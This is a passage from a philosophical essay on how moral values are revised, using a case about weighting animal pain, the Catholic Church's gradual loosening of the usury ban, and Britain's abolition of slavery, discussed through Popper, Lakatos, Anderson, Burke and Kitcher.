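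He could say that changing would cause trouble with his family and his cooking, but, as with Helen, such difficulties are relevant only to what he eats. He could also say that a tenth is his best estimate and that the right figure is as likely to be higher as lower. That is a good answer if he has compared pigs' nervous systems and behaviour with ours, but not if he started from a tenth and then looked for reasons to stay there.

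A worse defence of the status quo is to judge a change in our values by the values we already have, which will always seem to favour keeping them. Suppose Daniel counts an hour of a pig's pain as a tenth as bad as an hour of human pain, and has £100 to give away. A hospice could use it to prevent ten hours of human pain, and an animal charity could use it to prevent seventy hours of pigs' pain. He counts those seventy hours as equal to seven hours of human pain, so he gives to the hospice. If he changed the weight from a tenth to a fifth, he would count them as fourteen and give to the animal charity, which would be a mistake by his present weight.

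The same is true of any other choice. If Daniel uses his present weight to judge the decisions he would make with a different one, he will never find them better and will sometimes find them worse, so his present weight will always look like a local optimum. But a fifth would also look like a local optimum to someone who started with it, so this is no evidence for either weight. Roger White objected to this kind of dogmatism.

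The double reversal test has a similar problem. Suppose Daniel has to take a medicine that will halve his sympathy for animals. To offset this, he spends time at a farm sanctuary, which permanently doubles his sympathy, so the weight stays at a tenth. Years later he stops taking the medicine, and the weight is about to rise to a fifth. If you ask him beforehand whether he should try to prevent the rise, he will judge by a tenth and may say yes, but afterwards he will judge by a fifth and will probably be glad he didn't. In the story about the water supply, people could at least use the same standard at both times, such as how many diseases they could cure.

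Daniel needs a standard other than the weight itself to get any further, and he may find one among his other values. If he counts a dog's pain as half as bad as a person's and believes that pigs feel as much as dogs, he has to explain why he gives a pig's pain a different weight. If there are moral facts, he can also be wrong in a way that none of his values reveals.

That possibility also affects how far he should move once he accepts an argument. Suppose a friend convinces him that the right weight is at least a fifth. The smallest revision would take him to exactly a fifth, which is probably too low. The right weight could also be a quarter, a half, or more, and it would be another coincidence if it were the lowest one the argument allows. Even if his old weight was a careful estimate, so that figures close to it are more likely than distant ones, his best estimate should now be somewhat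 above a fifth, because the right weight may be higher than that but can't be lower.

If there are no moral facts, there is no right weight for him to miss, and stopping at a fifth is easier to defend.

### Keeping valuable things and keeping one's values

Cohen's principle gives people a reason to keep valuable things even when better replacements are available. They can do that without keeping their values as they are, so the principle helps Daniel less than it may seem to.

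People sometimes have to change their values to preserve valuable things. Suppose a councillor who cares little for old buildings is about to approve the demolition of a fine Victorian market hall so that a developer can put up a slightly better building. If Cohen is right, she has a reason to save the hall, however little she cares about it. She would be more likely to save it if she came to love old buildings, so his principle gives her a reason to change her values. Similarly, a gardener who loves novelty may dig up a beautiful garden every ten years to plant another, and he will go on doing so as long as his love of novelty stays the same.

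Daniel might answer that his way of valuing is itself valuable. Nebel applies Cohen's principle to practices and traditions as well as objects, and he allows that we may have some reason to accept our own values as given. A person's compassion, for instance, seems worth preserving. But the principle protects only what is valuable. To use it to defend counting a pig's pain at a tenth, Daniel has to show that this is a good way to value pigs, which his friend disputes. Unlike Cohen's principle, Chisholm's form of epistemic conservatism would give Daniel's view some support just because he holds it.

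Scheffler's version gives Daniel little more help. If Daniel loves an opera house that is worth loving, he has a reason to keep it open. But he loses that reason if he stops loving it, and nothing in Scheffler's principle implies that he should have gone on loving it.

Even if Daniel would be happier accepting his values as they are, that wouldn't show that they are correct. Nebel discusses Erin, who longed to be a great dancer, failed, became a painter, and trained herself to prefer painting. The change may have spared her years of frustration, which gave her a reason to want the new preference, but it didn't make a painter's life better for her than a dancer's. Similarly, if worrying about pigs would make Daniel miserable, he has a reason to wish he cared less about them, but their pain is just as bad either way. So Quigley's argument from contentment may justify staying with one's wife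 or in one's old house without showing that one's present values are correct.

Keeping a value may still be the best way to protect the thing valued. Suppose Daniel's fondness for a rare breed of pig is all that keeps the last herd alive. He has a reason, for the herd's sake, to avoid anything that might weaken that fondness. If a trust takes over the herd and looks after it just as well, he loses that reason, though he is as fond of the pigs as ever.

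## The ban on usury: a rule kept by adding exceptions

Daniel could change in an afternoon how much weight he gives to a pig's pain, but the Catholic Church took about four hundred years to change what it asked of lenders. In 1450 it taught that anyone who made a profit on a loan committed a mortal sin. By the late 1830s, Catholics could lend at ordinary rates of interest without objection from their confessors. No pope or council had withdrawn the ban, but theologians had kept adding exceptions until it applied to very little.

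### What the ban forbade

In the Middle Ages, "usury" meant any interest on a loan, not just excessive interest as it does now. Gratian, who compiled the Church's laws in the twelfth century, defined it as whatever a lender demands beyond the sum lent. Noonan (1966) explains in *Authority, Usury and Contraception* that by 1450 the ban covered loans to rich merchants as well as to the starving, and a lender who merely hoped for a profit was guilty of "mental usury". When an archbishop of Palermo asked whether he could set the ban aside to raise ransoms for captives of the Saracens, Pope Alexander III refused.

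The main reason for the ban was scriptural. In the Latin Bible, Jesus tells his followers to lend and hope for nothing from it, and the prophet Ezekiel lists usury alongside robbery and idolatry. Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) added a philosophical argument. People use wine by drinking it, so a merchant who charged for the wine and again for drinking it would charge twice for the same thing. Aquinas thought the same was true of money, because people use it by spending it, so a lender who charges a fee for its use on top of repayment is selling something that doesn't exist. According to an early version of Koyama's *Evading the 'Taint of Usury'*, people also complained that the usurer earned money in his sleep and that he sold time, which belongs to God.

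Three general councils condemned usury. The last, at Vienne in 1311–12, threatened to punish as a heretic anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin, so theologians could hardly propose repealing the ban.

But the ban applied only to loans. An investor in a partnership could share the profits if he also shared the risk, and he could buy the right to a yearly income from a piece of land. Most later disputes were therefore about whether a payment was really for a loan or for something else.

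### Neptune and Vulcan

An exception can improve a rule or merely keep people from abandoning it. Philosophers of science have tried to draw the same distinction for changes to theories. Their standard examples are Neptune and Vulcan, the planets that astronomers posited to save Newton's law.

In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its predicted course. Le Verrier sent his answer to the observatory in Berlin, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was shifting by about 38 arcseconds a century more than he could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He suggested that something unseen was circling inside Mercury's orbit, and a country doctor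 soon said that he had watched it cross the Sun. Astronomers searched for the supposed planet, named Vulcan, for decades, until Einstein's theory explained the shift without it in 1915.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper proposed that scientists should rescue a theory with an extra assumption only if the assumption makes the theory easier to refute. The Neptune hypothesis passes this test because Le Verrier told astronomers where to look, and they might have found nothing. The Vulcan hypothesis also passes, although it turned out to be false. It would have become ad hoc only if its supporters had decided that Vulcan was invisible.

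Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, argued in 1970 that we should judge a series of repairs as a whole. He imagined an astronomer whose planet strays from its predicted path. The astronomer posits a second planet, then a cloud of dust that hides it, then a magnetic field that disturbs the satellite sent to find the dust. The astronomer can test each idea, but he never blames Newton's theory. Lakatos called a series of repairs progressive if each one predicts something new and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the repairs only explain facts already known. By his standard, positing Neptune was a success and positing Vulcan was not, but nobody could have known this before astronomers looked for the planets.

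Observation can't confirm a moral exception, but parts of these tests carry over to values. A good exception needs a reason that people could accept even if they didn't care about saving the rule. It should also settle cases its supporters weren't thinking of, including some they would rather settle the other way. And the rule must still forbid something people want to do, or the exception only protects it from criticism.

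Suppose a vegetarian allows herself oysters because they have no brain and probably can't suffer. She must then allow mussels too, but not squid, however much she likes it. If she instead made an exception only for the ham at her mother's Christmas dinner, because refusing it is awkward, that exception would be a patch. But even the oyster exception gets a weaker test than Neptune did, because her verdict on squid can't come true as a prediction can. She can only ask whether she can live with it, given everything else she values.

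### Compensation for a loss

The oldest exception is easy to justify. Aquinas let a lender agree with the borrower on compensation if the loan deprived the lender of something he ought to have, because, in the translation in Liberty Fund's *Aquinas on Usury*, "this is not to sell the use of the money, but to avoid loss". Suppose a roofer lends a neighbour 100 florins until May, and the neighbour doesn't repay him until August. If the delay leaves the roofer unable to pay for his timber, and he owes the merchant a penalty of 6 florins, the neighbour should pay him 106 florins.

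The reason applies to more than loans of money, since someone who breaks a borrowed cart also has to pay for it. It also settles further cases against lenders. The roofer can't ask for 10 florins if he lost only 6, or for anything if he lost nothing. The English word "interest" comes from the Latin term for this compensation.

Profits the lender had forgone were a harder case. Suppose a merchant was about to put 100 florins into wool and expected to make 8 on it, but lent the money to a friend instead. Aquinas thought the merchant could not charge the 8, because he would be selling something he didn't yet have and might never get. Later theologians increasingly disagreed. In *Usury Redux*, a summary of Noonan's history *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957), Burke (2020) lists lost profits and losses incurred as grounds on which scholastic writers justified interest.

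This exception also has a good independent reason. Someone who keeps a fisherman's boat for a week owes the fisherman for the fish he would probably have caught, even though he might have caught none. The exception also excludes some lenders, since a man whose coins would have stayed in a chest gives up nothing by lending them.

Where there was little to invest in, few lenders could claim the exception for lost profit, and most loans still had to be interest-free. Once anyone with savings could put them into trade or land, almost every lender gave up a possible profit by making a loan. The exception then covered almost every loan, although its wording hadn't changed. So an exception can be a sensible repair when people adopt it, yet three centuries later it can leave the rule with almost nothing to forbid.

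### Three contracts that add up to a loan

The triple contract was more ingenious. Suppose a widow invests 1,000 florins in a merchant's business as a partner, and her share of the profit in an ordinary year would be 120. In a second contract, the merchant guarantees her 1,000 florins against loss, and in return she gives up 40 florins of any profit. That leaves her with an uncertain profit of about 80, which she sells to him in a third contract for a fixed 50.

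| What she has at the end of the year | Ordinary year | Very good year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership only | 1,120 | 1,300 | 0 |
| With the guarantee | 1,080 | 1,260 | 1,000 |
| With the fixed profit as well | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| A loan at 5% | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

The last two rows of the table are the same. But the Church allowed partnerships, insurance and the sale of an uncertain gain, and the triple contract only combined these three.

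The Fuggers, a banking family in Augsburg, relied on it. According to Legal Cheek's *Meet the Fuggers and their lawyers who masterminded the deal structure*, one cardinal's money made up 30% of their deposits, and after a scandal in 1509 they spent heavily on theologians who would defend the arrangement. Their best-known defender was Johann Eck, later an opponent of Martin Luther, who argued for a 5% return in a public debate at Bologna in 1515.

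Defenders pointed out that nobody would have objected if the widow had bought her insurance from a second merchant and sold her profit to a third, so they saw no reason to object when she made all three contracts with one man. Legal Cheek reports that theologians had already accepted partnerships and the insurance that went with them, and so could not reject the triple contract without reversing themselves. That isn't quite right, because lawful acts can add up to an unlawful one. A man may insure his house, buy petrol and strike a match, but he may not do these things to burn the house down and claim the insurance. Opponents could also say that a partner's profit was lawful because she shared the risk, and the widow shared none. In 1586 Pope Sixtus V condemned partnerships that guaranteed an investor's capital, but many theologians read his decree narrowly and went on defending the contract.

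The triple contract does badly on the first test. Insurance and partnership each have a separate purpose, but it is hard to see why anyone would combine all three contracts if she could lend at 5%. The triple contract also never stopped anyone from lending to a business at interest. Yet it couldn't cover a loan to a family that needed bread, because such a family has no business for the lender to join. It therefore separated commercial loans from loans to people in need. That is a sensible distinction, although its defenders' argument about three lawful contracts doesn't mention need.

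Cruder devices didn't do even that. Koyama describes fictitious sales, in which a borrower might "buy" cloth for 110 florins, payable in a year, and at once sell it back to the lender for 100 in cash. A lender could use this device on a starving man as easily as on a merchant. Many of the suspected usurers whom Church courts summoned in England had used it.

### Pawnshops and their running costs

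From the middle of the fifteenth century, Franciscan friars in Italy helped found charitable pawnshops, called *montes pietatis*, which lent small sums to the poor. Many of these pawnshops charged a little to pay their staff. Critics, including other friars, objected that the charge was money beyond the sum lent, which made it usury by Gratian's definition.

Pope Leo X settled the dispute on 4 May 1515 with the Fifth Lateran Council's *On the reform of credit organisations (Montes pietatis)*. The decree allowed a pawnshop to charge a moderate amount to cover its expenses as long as it made no profit, and added that charging nothing would be better still.

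This is the most convincing of the exceptions, because clerks deserve their wages whether or not anyone wants to save a rule about usury. Suppose a pawnshop lends 10,000 florins a year and spends 500 on clerks and storage, so it charges 5%. If it finds a cheaper warehouse and its costs fall to 300, it has to lower the charge to 3%, even if its customers are desperate enough to pay 20%. The decree doesn't cover a private pawnbroker who wants a profit.

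### What Rome said in 1745 and what it did afterwards

By the seventeenth century, according to Noonan, the revised rules could accommodate almost every modern credit transaction. But the ban itself was still official teaching. On 1 November 1745, after a new controversy about a contract, Benedict XIV restated the ban in *Vix pervenit*, a letter to the bishops of Italy. He wrote that a loan requires the borrower to return only as much as he received, and that any gain beyond that is "illicit and usurious". Lenders could not excuse themselves by saying that the interest was low, that the borrower was rich, or that he had put the money to good use.

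Many people today would consider those a lender's best excuses. But Benedict also accepted that circumstances outside the loan could entitle a lender to more than the sum lent, and that people could invest their money through other contracts. He declined to rule on the contract that had started the argument, and both strict and lenient readers could be satisfied with his position.

Burke dates the change in confessors' practice to between 1822 and 1836. Bishops asked Rome what to do about penitents who lent at the moderate rates civil law allowed. Rome replied that confessors should not trouble these penitents, provided the penitents were ready to obey any later decision of the Holy See. The Church's legal code of 1917 put the old rule and the new practice into a single canon. Under that canon, a lender could take no profit on account of the loan itself, but agreeing on the legal rate of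 interest was not wrong in itself unless that rate was clearly excessive.

The rulings of the 1820s and 1830s fail the tests, because Rome gave no reason why moderate interest was acceptable and left the ban forbidding little except high rates. But Rome didn't pretend to have a reason. It stopped enforcing the rule and left the theory open, much as the investigator in the murder case suspended judgement about Babbitt while she waited for evidence. But it is unclear what Rome could have been waiting for.

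### A small change in words

The theologians cared about consistency with earlier rulings. In *The Moral Problem of Discounting Genoese Paghe, 1450-1550*, a study of trade in claims on Genoa's public debt, Kirshner calls formal consistency the keystone of the ban. This history can be interpreted as a long exercise in minimal mutilation, but the theologians believed they were defending God's law, and neither Noonan nor Koyama describes them in Quine's terms.

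If the interpretation is right, whether the change was small depends on how we measure it. By adding exceptions, they contradicted as little official teaching as possible. A rule against excessive interest would have been easy to state, but replacing the ban with it would have contradicted three councils and Gratian's definition. Yet the exceptions eventually let Catholics make nearly the same transactions with a clear conscience as that rule would have, and either would be an enormous change from 1450. The exceptions took much longer, and for most of that time an honest lender had to consult a theologian to find out whether he was sinning.

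### Did the exceptions uncover the rule's purpose?

Noonan thinks the theologians preserved the ban's purposes. On his account, the Church wanted to protect the poor from exploitation, make the greedy share their wealth, and direct capital to where the community needed it. An absolute ban achieved this in a village economy. When the economy changed, a different rule served the same purposes better, and theologians effectively wrote it between 1450 and 1600.

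Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin are similarly sympathetic in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), which defends casuistry, the practice of deciding hard cases by comparing them with clear ones. In the clear case of usury, a man profits from his neighbour's distress, and a loan between two prosperous merchants doesn't look much like that. In a review also titled *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Gaffney counts their treatment of usury among the book's best historical sections.

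An article in the *Catholic Herald* also holds that centuries of debate showed what had been wrong with usury all along, but it says the objection was to interest charged simply for making a loan. In Noonan's account, the rule was not meant to stop a rich man from lending to another rich man at 5%, whereas in the article's account it was, unless the lender could point to a loss or some other separate reason for charging interest. If the exceptions revealed the rule's purpose, they did so less clearly than either account suggests.

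Noonan's version also fits some of the evidence badly. If the ban's purpose was to help people in need, Alexander III should have let the archbishop ransom his captives. Koyama quotes the thirteenth-century theologian William of Auxerre, who condemned usury as theft while admitting that it might bring the community some worldly good. Neither man treated the ban as a means to an end. Noonan could correctly reply that a rule may serve a purpose its defenders never mention, but this makes his account harder to refute.

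The exceptions are a better test. A theologian who wanted to protect the poor would have looked mainly at the borrower, and asked whether he was starving or fitting out a ship. But the exceptions for losses and forgone profits depended on the lender's circumstances. A busy merchant could charge a starving man for the profit he gave up by lending, while a widow with idle coins could not charge a banker anything. The pawnshops fit Noonan's account very well, and the triple contract fits it partly by luck.

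At one point Noonan describes the purpose more broadly as guiding people to love each other in their economic dealings. Almost any exception is compatible with that, so we can't use it to tell whether an exception was a good one. Popper made a similar complaint about theories that no observation could contradict. Noonan had a practical reason to look for a purpose. He was writing during the debate over contraception and argued that the Church could revise its ban in the same way. Pope Paul VI upheld the ban in 1968.

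Church Life Journal's *Revisiting the Catholic Prohibition of Usury* argues that practice and theory together defeated the ban. In its account, the triple contract was in practice a loan with interest, and theologians who allowed lenders to be compensated for lost profits conceded that money is productive. Earlier writers had denied this. St Gregory of Nyssa, for instance, had called interest an unnatural kind of breeding, since only living creatures reproduce.

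This argument is persuasive about the triple contract and more so about the fictitious sales. It is much less persuasive about compensation for a real loss or a pawnshop clerk's wages, which nobody needed to disguise. Some exceptions repaired the rule and others evaded it. A theologian who approved them one at a time, checking only that each was consistent with the last, could not tell the repairs from the evasions.

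### Who gained from keeping the ban

Some people had a financial reason to prefer adding exceptions to the ban over repealing it. Koyama (2010), in the published version of *Evading the 'Taint of Usury'*, argues that the ban lasted partly because it kept competitors out of the credit market, which let secular rulers, the Church and a small number of merchant-bankers earn monopoly profits.

Koyama's earlier version explains how this could work. A merchant who wanted to lend at interest needed a contract complicated enough to get past a Church court. Only educated merchants could write one, and the stricter the law, the fewer could manage it. Suppose a skilled merchant would earn 90 florins a year from lending if only skilled merchants could lend. In the model, he would earn 45 if moderately skilled merchants could lend too, and 30 if everyone could. If his legal training and the risk of a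 conviction cost him 20 florins a year under the strictest law, he would still make 70, more than twice what he would earn with no ban.

The Church could also gain, because repentant usurers had to give back their profits and often made donations. In 1305 Enrico Scrovegni commissioned the Arena Chapel in Padua to atone for the sins of his father, a moneylender whom Dante depicted in hell.

Koyama also points out that commercial interest rates in the Italian cities fell from 20–25% in the twelfth and early thirteenth centuries to 7–15% between 1250 and 1350. Successive church councils tightened the ban, though they might have relaxed it if churchmen had mainly been worried about ruinous rates.

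This is good evidence against the simplest version of Noonan's account, but it doesn't prove Koyama's. Churchmen who thought all interest sinful would also have tightened the law as lending spread, regardless of the rates or who profited. A barrier to competition should keep rates up, but they fell, though they might have fallen further without the ban. Koyama also accepts that many bankers took the teaching seriously and tried to comply with it.

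Even so, his argument suggests why a rule full of exceptions can be hard to remove. A banker who had paid to master the triple contract would lose from a plain repeal, since any neighbour with savings could then lend at interest without it. He could sincerely tell a theologian that the existing exceptions were enough, because they met his own needs. Small traders who had never learned to write such contracts would have gained most from repeal, but they were unlikely to take part in the discussion.

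## The abolition of British slavery: can small revisions correct a central error?

In 1788 Parliament limited how many captives a British ship could carry across the Atlantic. Fifty years later, about 800,000 people who had been enslaved in Britain's colonies were free. Parliament had repealed the rule itself, which no pope had done with usury. But for most of those fifty years it adjusted slavery without ending it, and slave-owners could tolerate most of the adjustments.

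On Carlson's account of the web of belief, a revision is large if much else depends on the thing revised. Much depended on slavery, including the debts of Jamaican planters, the price of sugar in London and what many British people believed about Africans. Anyone who wanted to change as little as possible had a reason to leave slavery until last, although it was the worst thing in the system.

### Better treatment instead of freedom

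Opponents of the slave trade began to organise in the late 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces their movement to the American Revolution and its aftermath. By 1792 the campaigners had sent the House of Commons 519 petitions. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, then persuaded members to add the word "gradually" to a motion to abolish the trade. The Commons chose 1796 as the final year, but the House of Lords let the matter drop, and the trade stayed legal until 1807. In the meantime, British ships carried more than half a million more Africans into slavery. Historians still argue about whether an immediate ban could have passed in 1792.

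The Act of 1807 freed nobody already enslaved in the colonies. Many abolitionists hoped that owners who could no longer buy new workers would take better care of the ones they had. In 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton asked the Commons to end slavery gradually. George Canning, the foreign secretary, answered with a programme of better treatment called amelioration. He wanted colonial governments to stop overseers from flogging women and from carrying whips in the fields, and to encourage marriage and religious teaching. The planters' lobby in London accepted this, but the colonial assemblies resisted much of it.

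By the tests used in the case of usury, the ban on flogging women looks more like a patch than a repair. If the reason for the ban was that flogging is cruel, the same reason applied to men. Someone who took that reason seriously would soon have asked what right anyone had to flog an adult for refusing to work. Canning's programme stopped well before that question, because the answer would have deprived the owners of their property.

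Abolitionists shared some of the thinking behind amelioration. The historian Padraic Scanlan describes how owners and abolitionists together produced a fantasy of grateful, orderly Black "peasants". Owners said that enslaved people already lived like peasants, and abolitionists hoped that freed people would.

Amelioration could prolong slavery by making it look more humane, but it also weakened slavery in a way the owners had not intended. Enslaved people used their new legal protections to bring complaints against overseers and managers, and by the 1820s they were petitioning colonial magistrates in groups. The case files went to London, where officials used them to criticise slave law and abolitionists used them to argue for immediate freedom.

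### What Anderson thinks moved opinion

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson lectured on Britain's abolition of slavery at the University of Kansas in 2014, in *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, and has discussed slavery several times since. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) asks how we can tell that a change in morals was progress without assuming that our own view is right. She answers that we should look at how the change came about. If people made it by a process that reduces bias, or by trying out different rules and learning from the results, we have some reason to trust it.

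She thinks that moral reasoning by the powerful alone is unreliable. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she points out that the powerful can impose rules on people who have little choice but to accept them, so we should expect those rules to favour the powerful. Slaveholders in the American South wrote at length that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, and debate did little to change their minds. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and there was no comparable flow of free workers seeking enslavement in the South.

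Even sincere opponents of slavery could reason in a biased way. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher, wanted to abolish slavery, but so slowly that most people born into it would have stayed enslaved for decades. He feared that a sudden end would ruin the owners and the economy. Yet he thought that women should have equal rights at once, because anything less violated their rights. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. Condorcet could have replied that he was avoiding disruption in both cases, since giving women the vote would bankrupt nobody. But he would still have been giving an owner's fortune more weight than thirty years of a slave's life, which a slave weighing the same disruption would not have done.

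Anderson uses the word "contention" for the practices by which people challenge the rules imposed on them. It includes argument as well as petitions, boycotts, strikes, escapes and the breaking of tools. People challenged British slavery in many ways. In the early 1790s, some 300,000 people gave up sugar grown by slaves. In the last days of 1831, up to 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose in revolt, and the authorities executed more than 300. In 1833, Parliament received over 5,000 petitions with about 1.3 million signatures and passed the Slavery Abolition Act that summer.

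These dates don't prove that contention caused the Act. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade* (2026), the historian James Walvin cited economic factors, while another, Gelien Matthews, pointed to the revolutionary conduct of the enslaved. Resistance also mattered more at some times than others. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, which studies past movements for lessons about its own, historians mostly agree that the threat of uprisings played no major role in 1807, when defenders of the trade invoked it more often than abolitionists did. A revolt in Demerara in 1823 did more to turn British opinion towards emancipation.

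A large protest can also be wrong, since crowds have demanded persecution as well as freedom. Anderson can answer this objection because, as a contractualist, she thinks moral principles are the ones everybody could agree to live by. If so, a slave's escape is direct evidence about morality, because it shows that someone doesn't accept the rule. This gives ethics something like the check that Quine thought it lacked. The check is imperfect because owners didn't accept emancipation either, and Anderson has to explain why their refusal counted for less. But even someone who rejects contractualism has to admit that the escapes refuted the claim that slaves were happy.

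She still says that we should begin with the principles we have, find out what happens to people who live under them, and ask whether those people can accept the results. This is close to Neurath's boat and to McDowell and Hursthouse's use of it. She adds that the people who benefit from an outlook shouldn't be the only ones to examine it. A planter in 1823 could examine his values honestly and still conclude that better treatment would cure any fault in slavery. He had no need to ask the enslaved people in his fields, who could have told him otherwise.

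### Trying it out

The Act took effect on 1 August 1834. It freed children under six, but most other enslaved people became "apprentices", who had to work for their former owners for up to 45 hours a week without pay. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) explains that the government meant this stage to prepare them for wage labour and planned for it to last four to six years, depending on their occupation. The government also took away the owners' power to punish workers and appointed paid magistrates to oversee the system. Apprentices protested and abolitionists campaigned against the system. It ended for everyone on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers.

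Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834. The disorder that planters elsewhere had predicted didn't follow. In 1862, the American abolitionist Lydia Maria Child cited Antigua and the other islands in *The Right Way the Safe Way* to argue that her own country could free its slaves safely. But Antigua was a favourable case, because it had so little spare land that most freed people had to go on working for the estates.

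Where there was spare land, many freed people left the estates. Encounter Books' *On the British Slave Trade, Abolitionism, and Amnesia* emphasises that former slaves took up subsistence farming, free labour cost more and was less reliable, and exports and profits fell. The planters had predicted much of this, and they were largely right that sugar estates would make less money without slaves. But whether this counts against emancipation depends on what the experiment was supposed to test. If it was supposed to test whether freed people could run their own lives, a family that left an estate to farm its own plot was a success.

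For this reason, Anderson wants those affected to help design such experiments and interpret the results. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) compares what happened after slavery ended in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In all three, freed people fought over the terms on which they would work, and they ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued they should have. They also partly corrected racist beliefs about what Black people would do with freedom.

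### Three beliefs that support one another

An owner's small revisions might never have added up to abolition, for a structural reason. Suppose a planter thinks that the law should let people own slaves, that sugar estates need forced labour, and that Africans won't work unless someone makes them. He gives his outlook a score of 5, based on how well these three commitments fit with each other and with his other beliefs.

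If he gives up any one of the three commitments, the score falls to 3. For instance, if he decides that Africans are as industrious as anyone else, he has to force people to work even though he thinks they would work for wages. If he gives up only the legal right to own slaves, he expects his fields to fill with weeds. Suppose the score is 4 if he gives up two commitments, because one awkward belief remains, and 9 if he gives up all three. With all three gone, free people would work for wages on estates that don't need a whip, under a law that forbids owning people.

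A reviser who changes one commitment at a time, and only when the change is an improvement, will stay at 5 forever. His outlook is a local optimum, like the level of intelligence in Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. With three commitments, he could escape by checking all eight combinations. But thirty commitments have more than a billion combinations, so nobody can check a whole value system this way.

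The trap depends on whose scores we use. Suppose an enslaved woman on his estate scores the same arrangements by how well they fit what she knows and cares about.

| Commitments given up | Planter's score | Enslaved woman's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| One | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| All three | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Every single change raises her score and also the average, so a reviser who counted both people could get from slavery to freedom in three small steps. I invented the numbers, and averaging is a crude way to treat a right not to be enslaved. But the example shows that an outlook can look like a local optimum only because the scores of some people who live under it aren't counted.

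Real scores also change. For a planter who faces revolts, boycotts and hostile magistrates, keeping all three commitments may now score only 2. Giving up one is then an improvement, and so is giving up the second and then the third. Contention may work when argument fails because it can make the existing arrangement harder to live with, even for someone who hasn't yet accepted any of the arguments against it.

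Finally, the planter doesn't know that giving up all three would score 9. He has never lived that way, and he may judge it by his present values, as Daniel judged a new weight for a pig's pain by the old one. He could have learned something about it from the results in Antigua. An experiment elsewhere lets people examine a very different arrangement without first adopting it.

### Burke and Popper

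Conservatives can accept that small steps sometimes get stuck and still argue that large ones are worse. Edmund Burke (1729–1797), the Irish-born statesman who attacked the French Revolution, thought that old institutions contain more practical wisdom than any one person can work out, so a reformer who pulls them down for an untested scheme can't foresee what else will collapse. Burke believed in reform but wanted to repair the faulty part and keep the rest.

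He applied this to slavery. In about 1780 he drafted a code to regulate the trade and the plantations until both could end, and he sent it to Dundas in 1792. One provision let a well-behaved man over thirty with three children from a lawful marriage buy his freedom at a price set by magistrates.

The argument from accumulated wisdom is much weaker for slavery than for the jury system. An institution that has lasted for centuries has probably suited the people who were able to change it. Colonial slave codes recorded a great deal of experience, but it came from people who wanted to get work out of slaves and prevent revolts. Burke's code would also have made a man's freedom depend on his age, his marriage and his good behaviour, which makes sense only if someone else had a right to withhold that freedom.

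Karl Popper gave a more modern argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineers, who rebuild society from a blueprint of the ideal state, with piecemeal engineers, who look for the worst evils and try to remove them. A piecemeal reformer can see what each change has done and undo mistakes. If someone changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused the damage.

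Some wholesale reconstructions have gone very badly. After 1975 the Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities and abolished money, private property and religion, and more than a million and a half people died in under four years. That is a strong reason to distrust anyone who wants to replace a whole value system, but a weak reason to oppose emancipation, which changed a few linked commitments and left Parliament, the churches and the currency in place. The jump from 5 to 9 is large for the planter but small compared with what the Khmer Rouge attempted. Abolitionists also didn't need to agree on an ideal society to agree that slavery was evil, so emancipation counts as piecemeal in one of Popper's main senses.

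Abolition fits Popper's other requirement, that mistakes be reversible, less well. Apprenticeship is a good example of a reversible mistake, since it worked badly and ended early. But a government shouldn't be able to take back people's freedom if exports fall. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. His attempt to restore it in Saint-Domingue led to a war that he lost and to the independence of Haiti. Waiting is also irreversible, because people who are freed twenty years late can't get those years back.

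Popper's method also needs people who can report mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted the institutions of an open society to have the same critical spirit as natural science. Jamaica had an elected assembly in 1820, but the great majority of its people were slaves and couldn't vote. Without pressure from people outside the assembly, piecemeal reformers were unlikely to identify slavery as the island's worst mistake.

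### Kitcher's conversation

Philip Kitcher, in *Moral Progress* (2021), has tried to describe a method that would have made such changes faster and less bloody. He thinks of progress as moving away from present problems rather than towards an ideal. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) sets out the steps. People who want relief from their situation bring a complaint. If the others agree that the problem is urgent, they propose solutions and try them out until everyone affected would endorse the result. Everyone affected takes part in the conversation, uses the best available information, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. On this account, a change is progress if it would survive an endless series of further conversations of this kind.

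Kitcher's method is local, but it isn't minimal mutilation. It starts from one complaint and puts no limit on how much people may change to answer it. If the planter and the enslaved woman had talked as equals, they would have had no reason to stop at banning the whip.

Critics object that Kitcher expects too much of conversation. Habits tend to resist talk, and people often change them only during a conflict. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan's reply, included in Kitcher's book, is titled "The Limits of Conversation". Kitcher himself says that the ideal conversation emerges from history if we compress that history and focus only on the heroes. For British slavery, that would mean leaving out the planters who had to be outvoted, the hangings in Jamaica and the money it took to pass the Act. His account may still describe a fair settlement, but it offers less guidance on how to get one from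 people who don't want to talk.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* raises a different problem, about a society in which everyone, including the women, accepts that women shouldn't study. Nobody complains, so the conversation never starts. Kitcher recommends that societies review such restrictions from time to time anyway. The paper objects that if progress is only what the procedure produces, he can't explain why they should. It wouldn't help to point out that the women's views came from an unfair upbringing. As with Martin's hypnotist, a bad origin doesn't show that a view is wrong, and on this theory there is no independent moral truth that the view could contradict. Kitcher must either appeal to a standard outside the procedure or accept that people have no duty to make progress where nobody objects. The paper leans towards the second option.

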